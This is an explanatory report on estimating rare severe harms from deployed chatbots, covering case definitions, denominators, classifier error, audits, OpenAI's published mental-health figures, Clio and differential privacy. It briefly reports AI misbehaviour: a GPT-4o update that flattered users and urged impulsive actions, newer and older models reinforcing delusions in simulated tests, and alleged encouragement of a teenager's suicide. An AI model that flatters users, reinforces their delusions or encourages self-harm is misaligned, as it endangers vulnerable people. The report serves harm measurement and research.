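# Measuring rare severe harms from deployed AI with biased and incomplete data

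## What is counted when AI harm is measured

Measuring AI harm means estimating how often AI systems in ordinary public use contribute to serious damage, and how many people are harmed. Companies, hospital researchers, journalists, regulators and courts all hold some of the evidence, but nobody has a complete record. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than one billion people use ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, each week. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would therefore affect more than 100,000 people. Yet a company that watched 1,000 test users before launch would have about a 90% chance of seeing no cases. The chance of seeing no cases among n independent users is (1 − 1/10,000)^n, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 30,000 test users, who would all have to use the system as real users do, and for as long.

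Testing can miss more general faults too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not caught the problem before launch. Much of the evidence on rare severe harm, meaning serious damage that occurs in a very small share of uses or users, has to come from what happens after release.

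The harms at issue are suicide and self-harm, delusions, dangerous medical advice, crashes of self-driving cars, help with crime, and destructive acts by software agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own and might, for instance, delete a firm's files). Most measurement so far concerns mental health, largely for practical reasons. The provider (the company that runs the system) has a written record of conversations about suicide, and relatives and doctors may notice a crisis. Lawsuits have added pressure to measure these harms. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life.

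Data on crashes are better, but they cover only one narrow product, self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could compare the reports with miles driven. Crime is harder to measure this way because, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out, attackers do not disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. The new reporting laws mostly do not cover destructive software agents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers loss of control over a model only if death or bodily injury results, so it would not ordinarily cover an agent that wiped a company's records.

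### Cases, denominators and time

Every count needs a case definition, the written rule that decides whether an event counts as a case. Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for suicide, and the user calls a friend instead of acting on them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports and submissions, accepts "near harm" and could list the event. The European Union's AI Act would exclude it, because the Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened, such as a death or serious harm to health. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and point out that none of them settles whether one model failing in the same way in many places is one incident or many. Counting press articles can also overstate the number of cases, since several articles may describe one person. *Mass Media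 Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news reports, found 71 articles about 36 cases.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that makes these choices explicit, "among S that O, how many R per T?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. They apply it to conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, counting those in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them, per calendar year. An analyst who counted teenagers instead of conversations would get a different number, and both numbers could be correct.

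The first half of the template specifies the denominator, which is the total number of people, conversations, messages or miles over which the analyst counts cases. Suppose a fleet of cars has 20 crashes in one million miles and, a year later, 30 crashes in three million miles. The number of crashes has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per million miles. A list of crashes without the mileage shows only the rise, and even that may be because more journalists were looking for crashes.

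Prevalence is the share of people, conversations or messages that show a condition in a stated period. Incidence is the number of new cases that arise in a population per unit of time. In a steady state, the number of current cases is roughly the number of new cases per month multiplied by their duration in months. If 30 users develop a delusion each month and each delusion lasts four months, about 120 users have one at any given moment.

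*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that users and people close to them had sent to a support group. Among the 84 accounts that stated how long symptoms lasted, the median was four months. A person ill for that long could appear in about 17 successive weekly figures, and adding those figures together would count that person 17 times. Death by suicide has no duration, so only incidence makes sense for deaths.

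Ascertainment is the chain of steps by which somebody notices an event, records it and counts it. A psychiatric patient whose delusions grew worse during long chatbot sessions is counted only if the patient mentions the chatbot, the doctor writes it down, and a researcher searches the records for the right word. If the chances of those steps are one half, one half and four fifths, the researcher finds one case in five. The situation was similar in a Danish study of hospital records, where doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. Its co-author Søren Østergaard told PsyPost that the study showed only "the tip of the iceberg."

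Providers can also miss harms they do not look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI therefore had no count of such conversations, although it held the records.

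If the four missing cases resembled the one the researcher found, multiplying by five would correct the total. Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases that reach the data differ from those that do not. For example, a person who has lost insight does not regard their belief as a delusion, and so has little reason to report one. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, relatives, partners and friends described loss of insight more often than people writing about themselves, by 38 percentage points. Part of that gap may instead arise because relatives write mainly about the most severe cases. Under either explanation, collecting ten times as many accounts by the same route would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

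### Messages, conversations, users and years

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations show a sign of crisis and that every user has ten conversations a week. The average is then 0.01 such conversations per user per week. If the cases spread evenly, so that almost nobody has more than one, close to 1% of users show a sign. If each person in crisis shows it in all ten conversations, the share is 0.1%. And if the people in crisis are also the heaviest users, with a hundred conversations a week against an average of ten, it can fall to 0.01%. Among a billion users, that is the difference between ten million people and 100,000. The conversion runs as follows:

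share of users = (share of conversations × average conversations per user) ÷ (average number of flagged conversations per flagged user)

Outsiders rarely know the last term. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives part of what the calculation needs. It estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of the users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. With 70 messages per average user (an invented figure), flagged users would average ten flagged messages each. The company's figures for suicide, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, can't be converted into each other by arithmetic because they use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation.

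The share of conversations rated high-risk can differ widely from the share of users who have had one. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and used a language model to score the health conversations for risk. Roughly one in five of these conversations was rated high-risk, but between 52% and 62% of users, depending on the country, had at least one. The 754 people who had asked about health averaged about 21 health conversations each. If they had all asked equally often and the risky answers had fallen at random, about 99% of them would have received one. The real share is much lower because some people ask far more than others, because risky answers cluster, or both.

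The relation between the units also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people have used the chatbot more often over the years. This tends to raise the share of users with at least one flagged message in a week, even if the share of messages that are flagged stays the same.

Estimates differ most when a weekly share is converted to a yearly one. If 0.15% of users show suicidal intent each week, the yearly share could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to about 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they are different people each week. For a fixed population of a billion users, that is 1.5 million to 78 million people. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they used OpenAI's weekly share to estimate a yearly total for the United States, about 12 million conversations in 2025 across all chatbots. Their method in effect counts each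 such user once per week, so a person in crisis for ten weeks adds ten to the total, while a person with five such conversations in one week adds one. They acknowledge that one user may have several conversations and that a long conversation may be counted more than once.

Surveys can produce much higher figures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is almost a hundred times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures do not conflict, because the survey recorded what adolescents remembered chatbots doing, while OpenAI's figure covers what users of all ages wrote in a single week.

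### Distress, bad responses, injuries and causes

Reports on AI harm often merge four separate things: a user in distress, a bad response by the AI, an injury, and an injury that the AI caused. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is the share of users in distress. Some people in any large population think about suicide, so the figure would be above zero even if every reply were faultless.

A bad response is a reply that falls short of a written standard, regardless of what happens next. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measure bad responses with their risk scores, and state that they never observed health outcomes. The results that providers publish about their own improvements also measure bad responses. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. That figure describes replies in tests, and the number of people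 harmed may have changed by more, by less or not at all.

An injury is damage to a person, such as a death, a psychiatric admission or a poisoning. AI caused the injury if it would not have happened, or would have been milder, without the AI. Clinicians who see a patient with both psychosis and heavy chatbot use can record the injury with some confidence and still not know the cause. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a "chicken and egg" problem as the reason for using the word "associated". The term AI-associated delusions follows that usage and means delusions that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them.

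A case can appear in one of the four counts without appearing in the one before it. A user with a stomach ulcer who shows no distress may follow advice to fast and end up in hospital. A person may die by suicide after a conversation in which every reply met the standard. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift over days or weeks into delusion or a suicidal crisis, and notes that disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people can accompany chatbot use even when nothing overtly unsafe appears in the text. A method that grades single messages could therefore find no bad response in a chat history that harmed the user.

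Mengesha and colleagues estimated that roughly 4 million US conversations in 2025 contained an undesired reply. They multiplied across the categories, combining the share of users in distress with the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% for the first half of 2025 and 8% by the end of the year. But OpenAI chose test conversations that were highly likely to produce failures, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the estimate may be much too high. Mengesha and colleagues care more about the trend, which a constant error would distort less than the level. Both the level and the trend describe conversations with undesired replies, not injuries.

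### Six sources of evidence

No single source covers all four categories. Chat logs show distress and responses but seldom what happened afterwards. Medical records and compulsory reports document injuries, while transcripts and court documents sometimes contain evidence about cause. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the gap in public knowledge on the large companies' deliberate opacity, and outsiders cannot access the chat logs, which offer the most complete denominator. Compulsory reporting has begun to cover chatbots under a California law, in force since the start of 2026, that requires reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

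| Source | Who creates the record | Is there a denominator? | Cases likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chat logs | The user and the AI system, in conversation; the provider stores the log | Yes: messages, conversations and users, though the provider decides what to publish | Injuries after the chat ends; signs that the provider does not look for or does not recognise |
| Donated transcripts and accounts | The user and the AI system, or a user or relative writing from memory; the donor chooses to share | Not for people who come forward because of harm; a recruited panel has its own members as a denominator | People who do not see themselves as harmed, who value their privacy, or who died without relatives finding the chats |
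| Medical records | Doctors and other clinicians | Partly: the number of patients, but rarely how many of them use chatbots | People who never seek care; patients whose doctor does not ask about AI or write it down |
| Incident databases | Journalists and members of the public; editors or software compile the entries | No | Private, minor or slow-building harms; events outside the English-language press |
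| Compulsory reports | Companies under a legal duty | Sometimes: miles driven for self-driving cars in California, seldom anything comparable for chatbots | Events outside the legal definition; companies that the law does not cover; events that the company never detects |
| Lawsuits | The parties, their lawyers and expert witnesses, including internal company documents | No, unless the company has to disclose usage data | Families who do not suspect the AI, cannot afford to sue, or settle before the evidence becomes public |

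## Estimating a rare rate with an imperfect classifier

Company chat logs come closest to a complete denominator, but they are too large for people to read. A provider that wants to know how many users show signs of psychosis therefore runs a classifier, a program (often a language model) that labels each record as showing the condition or not. When the condition is rare, the share of records flagged can be more than double the true share, even if the classifier labels about 99.9% of records correctly.

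### Why most flags can be wrong

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, so the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases. Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", as OpenAI does.

Let p be the true prevalence among users. Cases make up a share p of all users, and the classifier flags Se of them. Non-cases make up the remaining 1 − p, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 − Sp of them. The flagged share, q, is the sum of the two groups:

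q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The positive predictive value is the first term divided by the whole, Se·p ÷ q.

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% screens a million users, 0.07% of whom have the condition. It flags 560 of the 700 true cases and misses 140. It also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other 999,300 users, or about 999. The total is 1,559 flags, or 0.156% of users, and 36% of those flags are true. If 10% of users had the condition, about 99% of the same classifier's flags would be true. When a condition is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more false cases than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. In chat logs, the false cases might include a novelist drafting a character's breakdown, a nursing student revising for an exam, or a woman asking what to do about her brother's paranoia.

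### Correcting the flagged share

An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards. Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the expected false positives, and the denominator scales the result up to allow for missed cases. In the example, 0.156% minus 0.1% leaves 0.056%, and dividing by 0.799 gives back 0.07%.

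The corrected estimate is reliable only if the specificity is known almost perfectly. Suppose an analyst assumes it is 99.9% when it is really 99.85%. The classifier then flags 0.206% of users, and the corrected estimate is about 0.13%, nearly double the true rate. If the real specificity is 99.95% and the analyst still assumes 99.9%, the estimate is 0.007%, a tenth of the true rate. At 99.96%, the estimate is negative.

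Errors in sensitivity matter much less. An analyst who assumes 80% when the true value is 70% gets 0.061% instead of 0.07%. Non-cases outnumber cases by more than 1,400 to one, so a tiny change in the share of non-cases flagged outweighs a large change in the share of cases flagged. Specificity can also drift. A popular television series about psychosis could prompt enough harmless questions to lower it by 0.05 percentage points, which would look like a sharp rise in cases.

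### How many records people have to check

Specificity has to be estimated from records that people have checked by hand, and the rule of three gives a rough idea of how many are needed. If the false-positive rate is r, the chance that the classifier flags none of n true non-cases is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n × r is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if the classifier flags none of the n non-cases, the upper 95% bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n.

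A provider that checks 1,000 non-cases and finds that the classifier flagged none of them can rule out a false-positive rate above 0.3%. That is little help when the prevalence is 0.07%. To show that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 hand-checked non-cases with no false flags. At two minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours.

Even that much reading leaves the prevalence uncertain if the classifier makes some mistakes. With a specificity of 99.9%, the checkers would expect to find about 30 false flags among 30,000 non-cases. A count of 30 is statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 20 to 43. Putting those limits into the Rogan–Gladen formula, with everything else known exactly, gives a prevalence between 0.02% and 0.11%.

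### Making better use of human labels

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Estimating a rate, however, requires people to read only some of the records. The quality of the estimate depends on which records they read and whether the analyst knows the chance each one had of being picked.

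A weighted audit uses the fact that most classifiers produce a score as well as a yes or no. The analyst sorts records into bands by score, reads a large fraction of the high band and a small fraction of the low one, and then multiplies each case found by the inverse of the fraction read. In the example of a million users, the audit might go as follows:

1. Reviewers read half of the 1,559 flagged users' records and find 280 cases. Each stands for two people, which makes 560.
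2. They read one in ten of the 20,000 users who scored just below the threshold and find 12 cases. Each stands for ten, which makes 120.
3. They read one in 500 of the remaining 978,441 users and find none.

Reading about 4,700 users' records gives an estimate of 680 cases, compared with a true figure of 700. A simple random sample of that size would have contained about three cases. The audit also doesn't depend on an assumption about specificity, because reviewers have checked the flags and removed the false ones.

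The estimate is most sensitive to errors in the bottom band, where each case found would add 500 to the total. One unusual record or one careless reviewer could raise the estimate from 680 to 1,180. By the rule of three, finding no cases among roughly 2,000 people in this band is still consistent with up to about 1,500 missed cases. Lowering that bound to 100 would require reading almost 30,000 low-scoring records. A weighted audit therefore needs far fewer records to establish a firm minimum than a firm maximum.

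Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the machine labels with a small human-labelled sample. The classifier first labels every record. People then label a random sample of the same records, and the analyst subtracts the machine's label from the human's for each one. A missed case scores +1, a false flag −1 and an agreement 0. The average difference estimates the classifier's net error, and the analyst adds it to the flagged share:

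estimated prevalence = average machine label (all records) + average of (human label − machine label) (sample)

With 10,000 human labels in the running example, the sample would contain on average ten false flags and 1.4 missed cases. Subtracting the classifier's flag rate from the rate in the human labels would therefore give an average difference of −0.086 percentage points. Adding that difference to the classifier's overall flag rate of 0.156% gives a corrected estimate of 0.07%.

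This method is right on average whatever the classifier's faults, but for very rare conditions it can be less precise than ignoring the classifier. The classifier in the example makes mistakes on 0.114% of users, while only 0.07% of users are cases, so the correction is noisier than a plain count of cases. A later refinement reduces the noise by giving the machine labels less weight when they are unreliable. Deliberately reading the flagged records helps more. The table compares the standard errors of four ways to allocate 10,000 human labels among the million users, when the true prevalence is 0.07%.

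| How the analyst uses 10,000 human labels | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Count cases in a random sample and ignore the classifier | 0.026 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference with yes-or-no labels | 0.034 |
| Prediction-powered inference with down-weighted machine labels | 0.022 |
| Read all 1,559 flagged records and a random 8,441 of the rest | 0.013 |

Analysts can combine the last two approaches by oversampling high scores and weighting each correction accordingly.

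Human labels are needed in practice as well as in theory, because language models that grade mental-health conversations can err consistently in one direction. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four such models with human experts across 70,000 ratings of replies. The models systematically gave higher scores than the experts. They rated how informative a reply was reliably, but safety less reliably. A human-labelled sample can remove this kind of consistent bias, provided it comes from the same traffic and period as the records being measured.

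All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers mislabeled one in a thousand ordinary users as cases, even reading all the logs would give a prevalence of about 0.17% instead of 0.07%.

### Tests built from hard cases

Providers also publish results from test sets, but these cannot provide an estimate of prevalence, even though they contain plenty of cases. The designers chose the share of psychotic users in each test set, and because they did not sample the conversations from real traffic with known probabilities, no weighting can recover the real share.

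Precision measured on such a set also differs from precision in real traffic. Suppose half of 1,000 test conversations show psychosis. The classifier from the worked example would flag 400 of them correctly and perhaps one of the 500 non-cases wrongly, for a precision above 99%. In real traffic, only 36% of its flags would be correct. A test set can also understate precision if its non-cases are unusually tricky, such as fiction about psychosis, because the classifier will wrongly flag those more often than recipes and homework.

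Rates of bad replies have the same limitation. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI scored its October 2025 model as compliant with its standard 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Failures on the test therefore fell by about 89%. The company estimated that failures in such conversations in real traffic fell by 65%, but it did not publish the starting failure rate, so readers cannot work out how many bad replies remained.

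Hard tests are good for comparing models. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users, many of them designed as difficult edge cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models including GPT-4o. Because every model faced the same simulated users, the gap is good evidence that the newer models behave better under these conditions. But the percentages depend on the mix of simulated users, so they don't estimate how often models reinforce real users' delusions.

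### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

In a post of 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as did 0.03% of messages. Based on the 800 million weekly users at the time, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user shares into 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people respectively. These counts cannot be added together because some users show signs of more than one condition.

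OpenAI acknowledged the base-rate problem in a footnote, explaining that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. One in 10,000 is also the share of messages OpenAI reported for psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, only about 7% of flags from the classifier in the worked example would be correct.

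The company did not state whether 0.07% is the raw flagged share or an estimate that it had already corrected. If it is the raw share, the equation for q sets one limit. False positives cannot outnumber all flags, so the false-positive rate could have been at most about 0.07%, which means a specificity of at least 99.93%. That would be an impressive classifier, yet the true prevalence could still lie well above or below the published figure:

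| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | True prevalence if 0.07% is the raw flagged share | People, among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 0.03% | 80% | 0.05% | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 80% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.12% | 960,000 |
| 0.01% | 30% | 0.20% | 1.6 million |

The assumed rates are illustrative because OpenAI published neither one. If it had already corrected its figure, the uncertainty would depend mainly on how many records people had checked and how they had chosen them, which OpenAI also did not publish.

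Counting users instead of messages also compounds false positives. Suppose the system flags a user whenever it flags any one of that user's messages, and each user sends 70 messages a week (an invented figure). A false-positive rate of one message in 100,000 would then wrongly flag about 0.07% of users, as many as OpenAI reported in total. Some evidence suggests that not all flagged users are false positives. At 70 messages a week, flagged users would average about ten flagged messages each, as calculated earlier, whereas isolated random errors would produce about one. But errors can also cluster, and a novelist working on the same book all week could easily have ten messages wrongly flagged.

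The agreement figures OpenAI published concern a different question, whether a model's reply was desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two reviewers who approved replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%.

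None of this measures how well clinicians or the classifier can tell whether a user is psychotic, and OpenAI published no agreement figure for that judgement. They would probably agree almost perfectly on conversations with no sign of illness, but much less on the borderline ones that determine the estimate.

The October post also gave no margin of error and no breakdown by age, country or language, and it defined a case only in general terms. OpenAI's guide for classifying conversations covers psychosis and mania as well as "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions", but the post does not make clear whether a user with an isolated delusion counts towards the 0.07%. This is a serious gap for measuring AI-associated delusions, because a person can hold one fixed false belief without showing signs of a wider emergency.

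OpenAI called its numbers initial estimates that might change materially as its definitions and methods improved and as users' behaviour changed. It also noted that small differences in measurement could have a large effect on the results. The figures are best read as evidence that OpenAI's systems detect possible signs of crisis among hundreds of thousands of users a week. They do not establish the number of people with psychosis to within a factor of two, so a comparison with the background rate of psychosis would also be uncertain.

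### The dispute over checking the figures

Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, responded the day after the figures appeared. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he called the disclosure a small step and objected that without earlier figures for comparison, readers could not tell whether anything had improved. He wanted companies to publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his earlier warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

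Regular reports would help only if the method stayed the same or the company published enough information for readers to adjust for changes. In the worked example, if the true prevalence fell by half, the flagged share would fall by only 18%, from 0.156% to 0.128%, because most flags were false. A stricter classifier could produce a much larger fall with no change in users. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones. It could address this by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of traffic and publishing both results.

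Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail, not explaining why it chose these conditions and left out others such as substance abuse, and not committing to regular updates. It proposed independent audits that government agencies would carry out or at least be able to review. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that members of OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing do not know how the company arrived at the psychosis figure. By then OpenAI had added that its estimates "come with uncertainty" and might change significantly.

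Privacy is a real obstacle to releasing conversations, but auditors could instead be given confidential access. They could draw their own weighted sample, have clinicians label it under a written definition, and publish how many records fell in each score band, how many the clinicians read, and how many cases they found. Anyone could recompute the estimate and its margin of error from those counts. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given one outside group, Transluce, anonymised information about how real people use their chatbots for mental-health support, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. Anthropic has also published a study of Claude conversations, but its machine labels raise the same problems.

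Two later OpenAI publications gave no new prevalence figure. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported better replies on deliberately difficult tests and described a system that carries short notes about a user's earlier warning signs into later conversations. If OpenAI used such notes to count users in distress, it would probably find people whose signs are too faint to detect in any single conversation, and the published share could rise even if no more users were in distress.

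MentalHealthBench, a set of tests for the quality of replies, was released in September. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use, but figures for teenagers cannot replace an estimate for all users. Applying the 0.07% from October 2025 to the billion people who now use ChatGPT each week gives 700,000 people. This assumes that the users and the chatbot's effect on them have not changed over a year in which OpenAI replaced its default model and gained about 200 million users.

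## Privacy-preserving analysis of company chat logs

Checking a classifier by hand means reading thousands of private conversations, some about illness, debt or suicide. Several providers now avoid most of that reading by having a language model read the conversations, while staff and outside researchers see only totals and descriptions of large groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented system of this kind, built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot.

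Clio is good at showing what large numbers of people do with a chatbot, but its privacy rules remove most of what happens to only a few of them. Measuring the rate of a rare harm therefore requires a different method. A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, published in January 2026, shows how much that method can measure.

### How Clio works

Clio turns a pile of conversations into a list of topics that an analyst can browse:

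1. The analyst draws a sample. The main 2024 analysis used one million conversations from the free and paid consumer versions of Claude and left out business customers.
2. A language model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as the topic or the task that the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
3. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into a set number of clusters, placing each one with the nearest cluster centre.
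4. A model looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
6. A model audits the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Mistakes at the second step carry through to the end. Suppose a woman asks why her television flickers whenever she thinks about her neighbours. If the summary leaves out the neighbours, her conversation will end up in a cluster about faulty electronics.

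Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result reveals little about how well Clio classifies rare harms, because a topic found in one chat in 10,000 would appear in about two of the 19,476, and Clio could misclassify both with almost no effect on the score. In a separate privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, no cluster that reached the analysts contained private information.

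Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams received only the aggregated results. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

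Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that a local copy of Clio could leak medical details from artificial chats, and they do not accept that the Imperial audit rules out such leaks. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies, which would protect users better but hide more of the rare cases.

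### Why rare harms disappear

Suppose, for illustration, that Clio drops clusters with fewer than 50 accounts and the sample is 250,000 conversations. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will appear about 25 times. Even if all 25 conversations come from different people and land in the same cluster, Clio will drop the cluster. The sample would need about 625,000 conversations for a 95% chance of containing 50 cases. Because the rule also counts accounts, Clio would drop a cluster of 300 conversations if they all came from one man returning to the same delusion.

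Bigger samples are affordable. A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a run on ten million would have cost around $5,000 and included about 1,000 of these cases. But k-means would not necessarily put them in the same cluster, because it groups conversations with similar summaries. One user may believe he has overturned physics, while another may believe her colleagues are spying on her. The first user's conversation could end up in a cluster with those of 2,000 students asking for help with relativity. That cluster would easily pass the minimum and have a title about physics homework. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

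Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns that could be very consequential, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

Anthropic's safety staff switch off the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit for their investigations, and they can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees can see the output. Anthropic can therefore look for rare patterns that it would not publish, and outsiders cannot tell from the published clusters whether it has found any.

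Publishing totals for rare harms threatens privacy less than describing the cases. A statement that 30 of 1.5 million conversations showed a certain harm identifies nobody. The risk grows when the provider splits the 30 by age, country and topic, or describes what the users wrote. Readers can also work out a number that the provider left out. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", which reveals that the one remaining conversation was "high".

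### Adding noise

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions, so nobody can state exactly how strong they are. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

The condition means that adding or removing one record can barely change the chance of any published result. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Analysts usually meet the condition by adding random noise to every count.

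In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind that they built at Google. It chooses the cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. A language model then selects up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone.

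The chance of adding noise x to a count is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). With ε = 1, the value Liu and colleagues used for cluster sizes, the typical error is only about 1.4 conversations, which would not hide a cluster of 12. But this protects a single conversation, and a person may have many. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem. If each user could contribute up to 20 conversations, protecting all of a user's conversations at the same ε would require noise 20 times as wide, with a typical error of about 28.

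Random noise would hardly affect the count for a cluster of 15,000 recipe requests, but a cluster of 12 conversations about a suicide method would have a noisy count of zero or below 28% of the time. An empty cluster would have a noisy count of 12 or more just as often, so a reader would learn almost nothing from a count of 12.

Private clustering loses further information. Liu and colleagues compared several privacy settings and found that the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest to 300 at the strongest. The system recovered 72% of the topics found by a version without privacy protection at the weakest setting, but only 8% at the strongest. They suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation but could not determine which, though rare ones are the most likely candidates.

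The keyword list also makes the remaining clusters less precise. For example, a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The list has 200 keywords to cover everything people discuss with a chatbot, so it may not include one for delusions.

Google has used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to requests for Nano Banana, Google's image model, to make or edit pictures. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer design with the same type of guarantee and compares it with Urania and other methods.

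The noise added by differential privacy is a much smaller problem when the analyst decides in advance what to count. If 0.05% of 1.5 million conversations show a harm, the total is 750, and a typical error of 28 changes it by less than 4%. Analysts can therefore measure a rare harm with differential privacy as long as they keep the cases in one large total.

### Discovering a harm and counting it

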